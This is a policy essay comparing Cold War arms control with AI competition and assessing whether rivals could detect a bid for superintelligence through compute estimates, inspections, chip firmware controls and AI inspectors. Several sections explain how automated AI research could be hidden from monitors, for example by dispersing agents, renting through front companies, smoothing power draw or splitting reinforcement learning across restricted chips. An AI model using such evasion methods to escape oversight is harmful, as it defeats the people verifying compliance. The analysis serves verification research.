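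*Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt chairs, imitates the style of NSC-68 and includes a "blueprint for strategic victory". NSC-68 is a precedent for intense competition, but not much of one for competition under mutual deterrence, because in 1950 the Soviet Union could not yet destroy the United States. Its forecasts also call for some caution, because Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision.

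The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the United States had set up NASA and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and had begun funding more science teaching. A month after the launch, an outside panel warned in the Gaither Report that America might be unable to keep up in the long run. In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on nuclear competition, the political scientist Jasen Castillo calls this alarm misplaced, because America entered the 1960s well ahead in nuclear weapons.

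The race to the Moon is the best Cold War example of a rivalry that did not weaken nuclear deterrence. The rocket that launched Sputnik at the start of the race was a missile built to carry a hydrogen bomb. But the Saturn V, which took Americans to the Moon in 1969, would have been little use in a war because it was too big to hide and took too long to fuel. The Soviet Union could therefore lose the race without becoming any easier to attack. In a contest over AI chips, by contrast, the winner gains something its armed forces can use.

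American planners also used technology to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies in Europe, an approach they called offsetting. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons. That threat became less believable once the Soviet Union could answer in kind, so in the late 1970s the defence secretary, Harold Brown, and his research chief, William Perry, invested in guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. The United States later used them to win the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead. They probably also made Europe more stable, because NATO had less need to threaten nuclear war. But the political scientist Daryl Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, expects conventional weapons to become accurate enough to destroy nuclear forces too.

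Western governments tried to slow Soviet technology as well as outpace it. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to agree on goods they would not sell to communist countries. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, evaded the rules and sold the Soviet Union machine tools and the controllers to run them. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, which are harder to find and sink and so are a more reliable deterrent. When they worked, export controls on ordinary factory equipment helped keep Soviet nuclear forces vulnerable.

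### What the 1972 agreements left open

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that in effect accepted this.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two areas, its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, so both populations would remain exposed to retaliation. The second agreement, which the Department of State (1972) described as limited in scope and time, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 land-based missile silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. The ceilings for submarine launch tubes were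 710 and 950, respectively.

America could accept the lower numbers because it led in other ways. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that the freeze did not cover bombers, shorter-range missiles or the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Pentagon's annual reports show how the number of long-range warheads changed.

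| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Mid-1972 (SALT I) | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | More than 4,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The combined total almost doubled in under nine years, from 8,200 to 16,000. By 1990 it was about 23,300, counted somewhat differently. Analysts expected the 1991 START treaty to bring the arsenals back down only to about 16,000.

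MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and that two warheads always destroy a silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker must use all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 500 of the enemy's. With three on each, it can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333. In Jervis's terms, MIRVs shifted the advantage towards attack, although submarines at sea could still retaliate.

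One of the main reasons for developing MIRVs had been to overwhelm missile defences, yet both governments kept them after agreeing to ban most of those defences. In Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), the deterrence theorist Charles Glaser cites a report that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, decided early on not to seek a ban on MIRVs because the Pentagon strongly opposed one. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, thought the armed forces of both countries wanted to leave MIRVs alone.

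American officials also expected to benefit from their lead in MIRV technology. According to Castillo, this confidence had turned to alarm by the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its own, larger missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) attributes the huge American buildup that followed largely to the sense of vulnerability the Soviet programme created. A government that leaves one kind of competition open because it is ahead may regret it within a few years, a risk that is relevant to America's current lead over China in chips.

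### Accuracy and the hunt for submarines

No treaty stopped either country from making its missiles more accurate. By Press's figures, the typical miss distance of the best American ballistic missile in the mid-1980s was 183 metres. Upgrades since then have reduced it to the equivalent of about 60 metres.

Accuracy matters so much because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power. Halving the miss distance therefore does as much against a hardened target as making the warhead eight times as powerful. In 1985, two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo. With the missile's newer guidance system, the chance is about 96%. An American attack on 1,000 silos with two of these warheads each would have left about 210 silos intact in 1985 and would leave about 40 now.

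Soviet submarines may have been less safe from such an attack than they were supposed to be. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), a history of American intelligence programmes, concludes that the United States was much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, says the methods included networks of underwater microphones, sensors towed behind ships and the interception of radio signals. He also expects critics to object to how often the study relies on words such as "likely" and "could have".

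Brendan Green, one of its two authors, later quoted a former senior intelligence official who said that in the 1970s America could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". Even if the official was right, the Soviet Union could have retaliated from land. Glaser points out that Soviet submarines were most vulnerable while Soviet silos were still hard to destroy. The Soviet Union then improved its submarines, changed how it operated them, and began to deploy mobile missiles.

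Some of this competition may have made war less likely. Scott Sagan, another contributor to Mahnken's roundtable, argues that American tracking drove Soviet submarines back towards their own coast. Missiles launched from there would take longer to reach America, giving its bombers more time to take off. Green accepts the general point but notes that some Soviet submarines never stopped patrolling within range of American bomber bases and command posts.

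### The dispute over the nuclear revolution

Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once both sides have forces that can survive any attack and retaliate, further competition in nuclear weapons is pointless. Neither side can win a war, so neither gains by adding missiles or improving them. If he was right, countries that deter each other can safely compete in other things, because nothing they achieve will let either side win a war. That would support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument.

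Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), replies that the superpowers did not behave as though they believed it. His evidence is American government records from 1969 to 1979. He finds that civilian leaders wanted the arms race, contrary to the usual explanation that generals and arms companies pushed unwilling presidents into it. He also finds that Congress and the armed services resisted more often than they pushed. Civilian leaders used arms control to limit the number of weapons, because they feared the Soviet Union could outbuild them, but not the quality, where America was stronger. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made agreements harder to verify.

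Green thinks this behaviour was more or less rational. A retaliatory force that is safe today may not be safe in ten years, and the two sides may disagree about who is defending the status quo, as they did over Berlin. Even an advantage too small to win a war could reassure allies and force Moscow to spend money protecting its weapons. Keir Lieber and Press similarly argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that the fear of losing their retaliatory forces gives countries a continuing reason to race.

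Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that the theory says nuclear competition should fade but does not predict that it will. He also doubts that a nuclear advantage achieved much. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to make Moscow pressure North Vietnam, and the Soviet leadership did not respond. Fiona Cunningham, writing in Talmadge and colleagues' roundtable, adds that American leaders never explained how a better arsenal would make Moscow back down if the Soviets could still destroy several American cities. China kept a small arsenal for decades and apparently saw no need to match its rivals.

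Glaser concedes that he and others underestimated how vulnerable Soviet forces might become, and that the theory probably needs qualifying. But he thinks a country gains little from a limited advantage if retaliation would still be devastating. Green himself believes that America came close to escaping the nuclear stalemate but did not.

The evidence from the 1970s supports the critics' account of how governments behaved, though Jervis's defenders are probably right that the advantage was of little use in a crisis. The critics' point matters more for MAIM because MAIM depends on governments tolerating a vulnerability, and American leaders kept trying to escape theirs even though they could have tolerated it.

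### Star Wars and the war scare of 1983

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan publicly proposed to escape mutual vulnerability. His Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, was a research programme for stopping ballistic missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. It challenged the purpose of the ABM Treaty, although lawyers disagreed about how much development the treaty allowed.

The Soviet Union did not attack, and had little reason to, because adding warheads and decoys would probably have cost less than shooting them down. Nitze, by then an adviser to Reagan, said in 1985 that any defence would have to be cheaper than the weapons needed to defeat it. The Strategic Defense Initiative never met that test. It had cost about $30 billion and deployed nothing by the time the Clinton administration ended it in 1993.

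Star Wars, Reagan's missile defense program, did obstruct diplomacy. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to scrap all their ballistic missiles, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on confining Star Wars research to the laboratory. Deterrence survived this attempt to escape it, but Star Wars was public, slow and fairly easy to counter, whereas an intelligence recursion could be secret and fast.

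In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Many historians believe that Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. If Miles is right, deterrence was more stable during intense competition than the usual account suggests, and the episode is only weak evidence against MAIM.

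There is better evidence that the two sides misunderstood each other for years, even though each could count the other's weapons by satellite. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study, which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. American intelligence agencies nevertheless kept warning that Soviet leaders might think they could win one, partly because the Soviet Union had built deep shelters for party officials. Soviet commanders were convinced that America had built its missile fields for a first strike.

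### What carries over to AI

The Cold War supports the main hope in "Superintelligence Strategy", because two hostile powers competed intensely for decades without fighting a nuclear war. Perkovich credits the ABM Treaty and later limits on missiles with preventing an even more wasteful race. But when the superpowers limited one kind of weapon, they tended to put more effort into the kinds they had not limited.

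Even before SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union had continued their competition in areas that an arms agreement left open. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that they never agreed on a number, and that the test ban they signed that year left out underground tests. Both countries kept testing underground. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that even the START talks helped the United States shift the nuclear balance in its favor. If governments agreed to ban intelligence recursion, laboratories would probably move to the nearest thing the ban allowed, such as AI systems that did nearly all the research while a human approved each step.

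Nuclear deterrence could survive much of this competition because it had a wide margin for error. Even 40 surviving missiles could kill millions of people, whereas a partly successful act of sabotage may delay an AI project by only a few weeks. Countries could also restore nuclear deterrence by protecting their own forces. When Soviet submarines became vulnerable, Moscow moved them somewhere safer, which made retaliation more certain again. Protecting data centres makes sabotage less certain to work, so each side's natural response to fear would gradually weaken MAIM.

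Three other differences matter for AI.

The government paid for the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but companies now finance most AI development. A president who promised restraint would therefore have to impose it on firms with their own customers and shareholders. Rivalry between those firms could also drive a race that neither government wants. Government laboratories were rivals too. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, liked to tell Russian colleagues that his laboratory's real enemy had been Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, and they replied that their own laboratories had had the same rivalry.

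**AI chips serve both the economy and weapons.** Nixon and Brezhnev could freeze missile launchers without hurting the economy, because launchers have no civilian use. A similar freeze on AI chips would also limit the computing power available to hospitals and banks, so governments would be much more reluctant to accept one, and a buildup would be much easier to excuse.

MAIM relies on sabotage beforehand instead of retaliation afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it is a form of pre-emption, so its closest Cold War parallels are proposals to attack a rival's bomb programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two such proposals. Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's programme. The United States did neither, and it coexisted with both countries as nuclear powers after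 the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China tested one in 1964.

That history counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's premise that no superpower would stay passive. They could answer that neither bomb gave its owner an insurmountable advantage, that a rival on the verge of superintelligence might be more frightening, and that cyberattacks are less drastic than bombing. But Daley points out that some Cold War agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that could end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The more AI differs from the bomb in this way, the more reason a rival has to carry out its threats, and the less we can infer from the Cold War about whether the leader would stop.

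Russian archives could settle part of the argument, though Green acknowledges that a full account of Soviet motives must wait until more of them open. If the records show that American missile accuracy and submarine tracking made Soviet leaders more willing to launch on warning of an attack, the permitted competition was more dangerous than the absence of war suggests. If Soviet leaders paid little attention to these advances, the competition was safer than Green's work implies. For AI, the most useful evidence would be how laboratories and governments responded to a first agreement restricting automated research. The precedent would favour the strategy if they turned to commercial products and left their largest data centres exposed. If they turned to close substitutes for the banned research, or to protected sites and reserves of chips, they would be repeating what happened after SALT I.

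## Whether computing capacity built for the economy can be told apart from a bid for superintelligence

A civilian uranium industry can shorten a country's path to a nuclear weapon. Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3 to 5% of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Natural uranium contains only 0.7%, and enriching it to reactor grade takes well over half the work of enriching it to bomb grade. A country with plenty of centrifuges and reactor fuel therefore has breakout capacity, meaning resources held for ordinary purposes that it could quickly turn to a forbidden one.

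Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. For Iran, analysts assumed a bomb would need 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount international inspectors treat as enough. Producing that from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran about 5,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium, each capable of a little under one unit a year, so breakout would have taken about a year. Before the deal, American officials had put it at two or three months. Iran later installed faster machines and built up a stock of uranium already enriched to 60%, and by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days. These estimates don't include the time Iran would need to build a working weapon from the uranium.

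A breakout time of one year would have let inspectors raise the alarm and governments respond, but Iran's 12 days left them very little time. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, although American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Breakout capacity can provoke an attack even if its owner has not decided to use it. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a large enough stock of commercial AI chips might also provoke one.

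### How quickly existing chips could train a new model

A similar estimate for AI needs only one formula:

Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, one million chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second carry out 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. They would finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

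The research group Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format long used for training. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts operations in an 8-bit format, in which the H100 is about twice as fast. A developer who trained in 8 bits could therefore roughly halve the times given here.

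A site with a million H100-equivalents already exists. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* identifies SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre and puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

Estimates of national totals are rougher. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that world capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which would put the number running in late 2026 at about 40 million. In October Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about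 10% in China. Applying those shares to the 40 million gives about 29 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 4 million for China.

The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers have probably exceeded that since. Epoch AI also found that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would be about ten times the size of Grok 4's. Outsiders have to extrapolate because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use for training. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies know the figure and could release it immediately.

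| Chips used, in H100-equivalents | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site (81,000) | 6 months | 5 years |
| A tenth of China's total (400,000) | 36 days | 1 year |
| Colossus 2 (1.2 million) | 12 days | 4 months |
| A tenth of America's total (2.9 million) | 5 days | 50 days |
| China's total (4 million) | 4 days | 36 days |
| America's total (29 million) | 12 hours | 5 days |

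No government would switch off every other use of AI, so the rows for a tenth of each country's chips are more realistic than the national totals. Even those rows are optimistic, because the chips are spread across many sites and the links between distant sites are slow. If utilisation fell to 10%, a tenth of China's chips would need almost five months for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

America's breakout time for a very large training run is probably weeks, while China's is several times longer. American analysts watching China would therefore have more warning than Chinese analysts watching America.

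Physics fixes how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, but nobody knows how many operations would produce a superintelligence, or whether any number would do it without new ideas. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites research showing that the number needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that continued while installed capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, then a year from now a country could train in about 50 days a model that would take it a full year today. A treaty limit set in operations would quickly go out of date, because the same number of operations would produce a more capable model each year.

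The newest and largest models are a partial exception. Their training runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips, so each new run takes up a larger share of that stock and should be harder to hide among ordinary business computing.

### Why automated research is harder to spot than training

An intelligence recursion consists largely of running AIs that do research, which makes it much less conspicuous than one enormous training run. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. If the work divided perfectly, the copies would match a million human researchers. Many research problems have to be solved in order, so the actual gain would be smaller, but even a small fraction of a million researchers would outnumber the staff of any laboratory.

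The number of chips needed to run 10,000 copies of an AI model depends on the model. If each copy needed eight H100-equivalents, they would need 80,000 in total, almost exactly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site and less than 0.3% of America's capacity. If each needed 100, they would need a million, which is most of Colossus 2's capacity.

Companies already run capacity on this scale for their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that over the year it divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users. A tenth of the users' half would have been enough to run the 10,000 copies at eight chips each. OpenAI would only have had to give the models different work, without changing any hardware, whereas Iran would have had to reconnect its centrifuges.

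The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than raw computing power. Li found that it grew 4.6-fold in a year because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. Companies want this capacity for coding assistants and office software, but a recursion would need it too.

The need to run experiments and the number of chips available limit how far a company could get by reassigning chips. Human and AI researchers both have to test their ideas, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Ten thousand AI researchers would soon have to wait for computing power to run their tests. If OpenAI had moved every chip serving customers to research in 2025, it would only have doubled its computing power for research. That would be far from enough to speed up research tenfold unless the AI researchers also made much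 better use of each experiment.

Commercial pressure also limits how many chips a company could divert to a bid for superintelligence. Demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*), so a company that diverted many chips would lose a lot of revenue, and its customers would notice slower service or higher prices. A rival's analysts could watch for those changes, but shortages also cause them, and a company could easily explain away the effects of diverting a tenth of its chips.

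### The line between assisted and autonomous research

Threats aimed only at an intelligence recursion would spare ordinary AI companies, provided that rivals could tell fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. Wildeford sees no clear red line in AI development and expects a "salami slicing problem", in which a country advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A commenter defending the strategy beneath the article replies that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a clear red line. The commenter thinks such a project would probably take months and that outsiders could detect and disrupt it.

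The defence is weaker if most of the acceleration comes before full autonomy. Suppose a project takes human researchers 100 days, and AI systems can do 91 days' worth of it 100 times faster. The automated part then takes less than a day and people need nine days for the rest, so the project takes about ten days. "Superintelligence Strategy" uses a tenfold acceleration as its example of a dangerous recursion, but here people are still doing almost a tenth of the original work, and the laboratory could truthfully call its research AI-assisted.

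In the same example, full autonomy would still cut the project from ten days to one, if experiments kept up, and it would remove the last people who could notice something going wrong. Governments might reasonably choose it as a red line for that reason, but by the time a rival crossed it, that rival would already have made most of a decade's progress in a year.

Leading laboratories are already some way along this path. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace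 the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This delay, which is an experiment, would have little point if the models did not contribute to that research.

A foreign intelligence service therefore cannot treat the use of AI agents in research as a warning sign, since every leading laboratory uses them. It would have to learn how often people still reject or change what the agents propose. That depends on a company's working habits, which a spy inside the company could observe. Satellites could not detect a change in these habits, because it can happen over a few months without new buildings or chips.

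### Factories raise the value of a successful bid

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a country with plans for a missile shield would still need the industry to build it, so ordinary factories make a bid for superintelligence more rewarding.

Suppose the shield needs 10,000 interceptors. A country that can make 500 a year would take 20 years to build them, and one that can make 5,000 a year would take two. If a rival catches up in AI after four years, only the second country will have finished its shield before losing its lead. A superintelligence would presumably improve the factories too, but it would have to start with the machines, robots and trained workers already there. Drone plants and shipyards can therefore increase what a country stands to gain from superintelligence, even though they don't help it train one.

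America has about seven times as many AI chips as China, while China has considerably more manufacturing capacity. By this reasoning, an American bid for superintelligence might succeed sooner, while a Chinese one might lead to weapons faster. Each government therefore has some reason to fear the other's advantage, and the strategy's competitiveness measures would have America build up its weaker manufacturing.

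The need for factories also gives rivals some protection. Satellites can detect a country starting to build thousands of missile interceptors, so a rival unsure about a training run might wait for that clearer sign before attacking anything. The same applies to submarine-hunting drones, but not to cyberweapons, which need no factory and could be ready the same day as the model.

### What outsiders can see

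Observers can measure the size of a data centre fairly well without entering it. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images, the site's cooling equipment, company statements and what is known about Huawei's chips. It expects the site to grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A Chinese declaration about Horinger would be easy to check against such estimates.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites would also find undeclared data centres easily. That is probably right for very large ones. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, and a government could hardly hide a project that size. Smaller sites would be harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range wider than the computing capacity of Colossus 2.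 To use such chips for one big training run, China would have to gather them at a few sites with a great deal of power. But AIs doing research mostly exchange text and code, which needs far less bandwidth than training, so China could spread 10,000 of them across dozens of unremarkable buildings.

Chinese companies can also generally rent computing power abroad under current American export rules, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave that out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Banks already do something similar, so this requirement is among the easier measures to introduce. It would reveal who was renting large clusters, but it would not cover chips inside China, and a determined government could rent through front companies.

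None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. Large training runs tend to draw power in synchronised surges, so electricity records might hint that one is under way, but operators have their own reasons to smooth out the surges. Automated researchers' use of the chips would also look much like customers' use.

### Declared sites and inspections

Daley sets out a model agreement under which America and China would each have to declare any training run above a set number of operations before starting it. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if they did not match. Either side could still train whatever it liked, as long as it declared large runs first.

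Such an agreement could probably catch a large undeclared run if the records arrived often enough. By the figures above, a tenth of America's chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about five days, so a secretariat that received records monthly might learn of it weeks after it ended. A developer might also split a run into stages that each fell below the limit, unless the rules added up all the training that went into one model. A more serious gap is that the agreement covers only training. A laboratory could start thousands of automated researchers without declaring anything until it was ready to train their first successor.

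On-site inspections could close part of this gap. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest visits to check the number of chips in a building against the number declared, cameras that reveal tampering, and supervised disposal of old chips so that nobody can secretly resell them. Nuclear inspectors have used similar cameras for years, so counting chips is the most ready for use of these measures. It would detect missing chips, but not a change in the work given to chips that were still in their racks.

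To find that out, inspectors would need to examine software, job records and perhaps the models themselves, which are the secrets each side most wants to protect. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that gives one side confidence can also expose the other's weaknesses, and Daley applies this argument to AI. Better analysis tools make the problem worse, because inspectors who can use them to detect more cheating from a set of records can also learn more about how the laboratory works.

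Monitoring also requires the leading country to give its rival early warning. Daley thinks it would have no incentive to do so if its lead could become permanent. Mutual assured AI malfunction assumes that a lead could become permanent. If so, the leader would accept inspectors only under a credible threat of sabotage, so inspection would depend on deterrence already working.

### Chips that enforce the rules

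Another approach is to have the chips report or block certain uses. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several such features, most of which manufacturers could add through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip.

| Feature | What it could detect or stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A chip moved to the wrong country | Anything the chip does in the right one |
| Licence that needs regular renewal | A smuggled chip, once its licence runs out | Forbidden work under a valid licence |
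| Limit on which chips can connect | A large cluster assembled without permission | Many small groups running AI researchers |
| Separate modes for training and inference | Training on chips cleared only to run models | Automated research with existing models |
| Tamper seals and motion sensors | Attempts to open or move the chip | Misuse through ordinary software |

The mode restriction, which would lock a chip into inference, comes closest to separating economic use from a bid for superintelligence. A recursion has to train each new generation of AI, and a locked chip could not do that training. The restriction would not stop research between generations, though the experiments would also need chips cleared for training. Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, blurs the boundary. A model makes many attempts at a task, and developers then adjust its weights according to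 the results. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference, so a laboratory could run them on restricted chips and send the results to a smaller number of unrestricted ones.

These features vary in readiness. Nvidia's H100 already has secure areas that protect companies' data, and Hendrycks and colleagues think manufacturers could adapt them. Location checks are probably the simplest, because signal delays can show where a chip is to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. Reliable modes that could withstand a government with its own chip engineers would take much longer. Hendrycks and colleagues say the features are not meant to provide perfect security, and designed them mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

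Firmware controls have an additional weakness against China, because Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which an American firmware rule does not affect. China would have to install comparable features on its own chips and let Americans verify them, and America would have to do the same for China. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, and a licence that both governments had to renew could serve as one. It would stop a dangerous project without a missile strike, but it would also let Beijing switch off chips that American hospitals and banks depended on. Congress would be very unlikely to accept that unless the switch covered only a few declared research sites.

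### AI inspectors

An AI system could in principle read a laboratory's code and commands on site and report only whether the laboratory was keeping to the rules. Both sides could agree to erase the AI afterwards so that it would not retain trade secrets, as a human inspector would. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Of the four remedies, it is the only one that could check directly whether a laboratory was serving customers or designing a successor AI. It might also detect how much of the research people were still directing.

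It is also the furthest from use between rival governments. Each side would need to trust an inspector that the other had helped to build, and would worry that it contained hidden instructions. The host might feed it false records, so it would still depend on secure chips and a correct count of them. It could not detect anything at a site the host had never declared. A short verdict reduces the risk of espionage, but a government that received only the word "violation" would have to decide whether that was enough reason to sabotage a rival's project.

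Outsiders can currently tell how much computing power a country has much better than they can tell what it is for. In a bid for superintelligence, governments have the best chance of detecting very large training runs and are most likely to miss automated research. This is a serious problem for a strategy that treats an intelligence recursion as the main act worth deterring while also recommending building more of the chips that could run one.

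A trial could show whether the problem is permanent. A cloud company could let one team hide a small automated research project among its ordinary customers while teams of inspectors, each with a different set of records and tools, tried to find it. If the inspectors found it within a few days using records that revealed no valuable secrets, governments could tolerate a lot of civilian capacity. If they needed weeks, or full access to the company's code, a cautious rival would have to treat every large data centre as capacity that could quickly be turned to a bid for superintelligence. Laboratories could also help by reporting how much faster their research goes when they give AI researchers more chips. If extra researchers achieve little without extra experiments, the chips that serve customers are less threatening than one would expect from their number.

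## Whether making AI chips in America insures against a war over Taiwan

If China attacked Taiwan, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, but their owners would struggle to buy more. Hendrycks and colleagues call Taiwan the sole source of high-end AI chips and note that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within a decade at 10% or more. They expect an invasion or even a blockade to hurt the West more than China, which has been building its own chip industry.

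"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments subsidise advanced chip factories at home, where they cost more to build. It compares this to the Manhattan Project, which spent heavily on enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee as well as on designing the bomb at Los Alamos. It also argues that a country with its own factories would have more bargaining power.

A factory at home protects the supply only if the rest of the work can also continue without Taiwan.

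### From design to server

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the world's leading AI chips, and a war in Asia would leave that work largely intact. They send nearly all their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories print the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and then cut them into chips.

TSMC has advanced factories in both Taiwan and Arizona, but the Arizona factories produce far less. The industry analyst Handel Jones estimates that they make about 30,000 wafers a month, while Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced ones, according to SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese broadcaster's account of a New York Times report. The technology used for Arizona's wafers is also about two generations older.

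An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Micron, the main American producer, does much of its manufacturing in Asia. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) points out that new American factories will still depend on SK Hynix for memory and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print circuits. A war confined to Taiwan might spare both suppliers, though shipping from South Korea would be at risk.

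Packaging is the most serious gap. At this stage a factory mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base, with connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵*, from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA, 2026), cites a New York Times report that TSMC does almost all advanced packaging, and that this has made America more dependent on Taiwan than before. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, which TSMC now makes in Arizona, still went abroad for crucial packaging steps, which take place in Taiwan.

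Finally, an assembler puts the packaged chips into servers. Taiwanese companies do much of this work, but they have plants in several countries, including Mexico and the United States, and could move it more easily than chip making.

| Stage | United States | Taiwan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Most leading AI chips | Little | Some, mainly in China |
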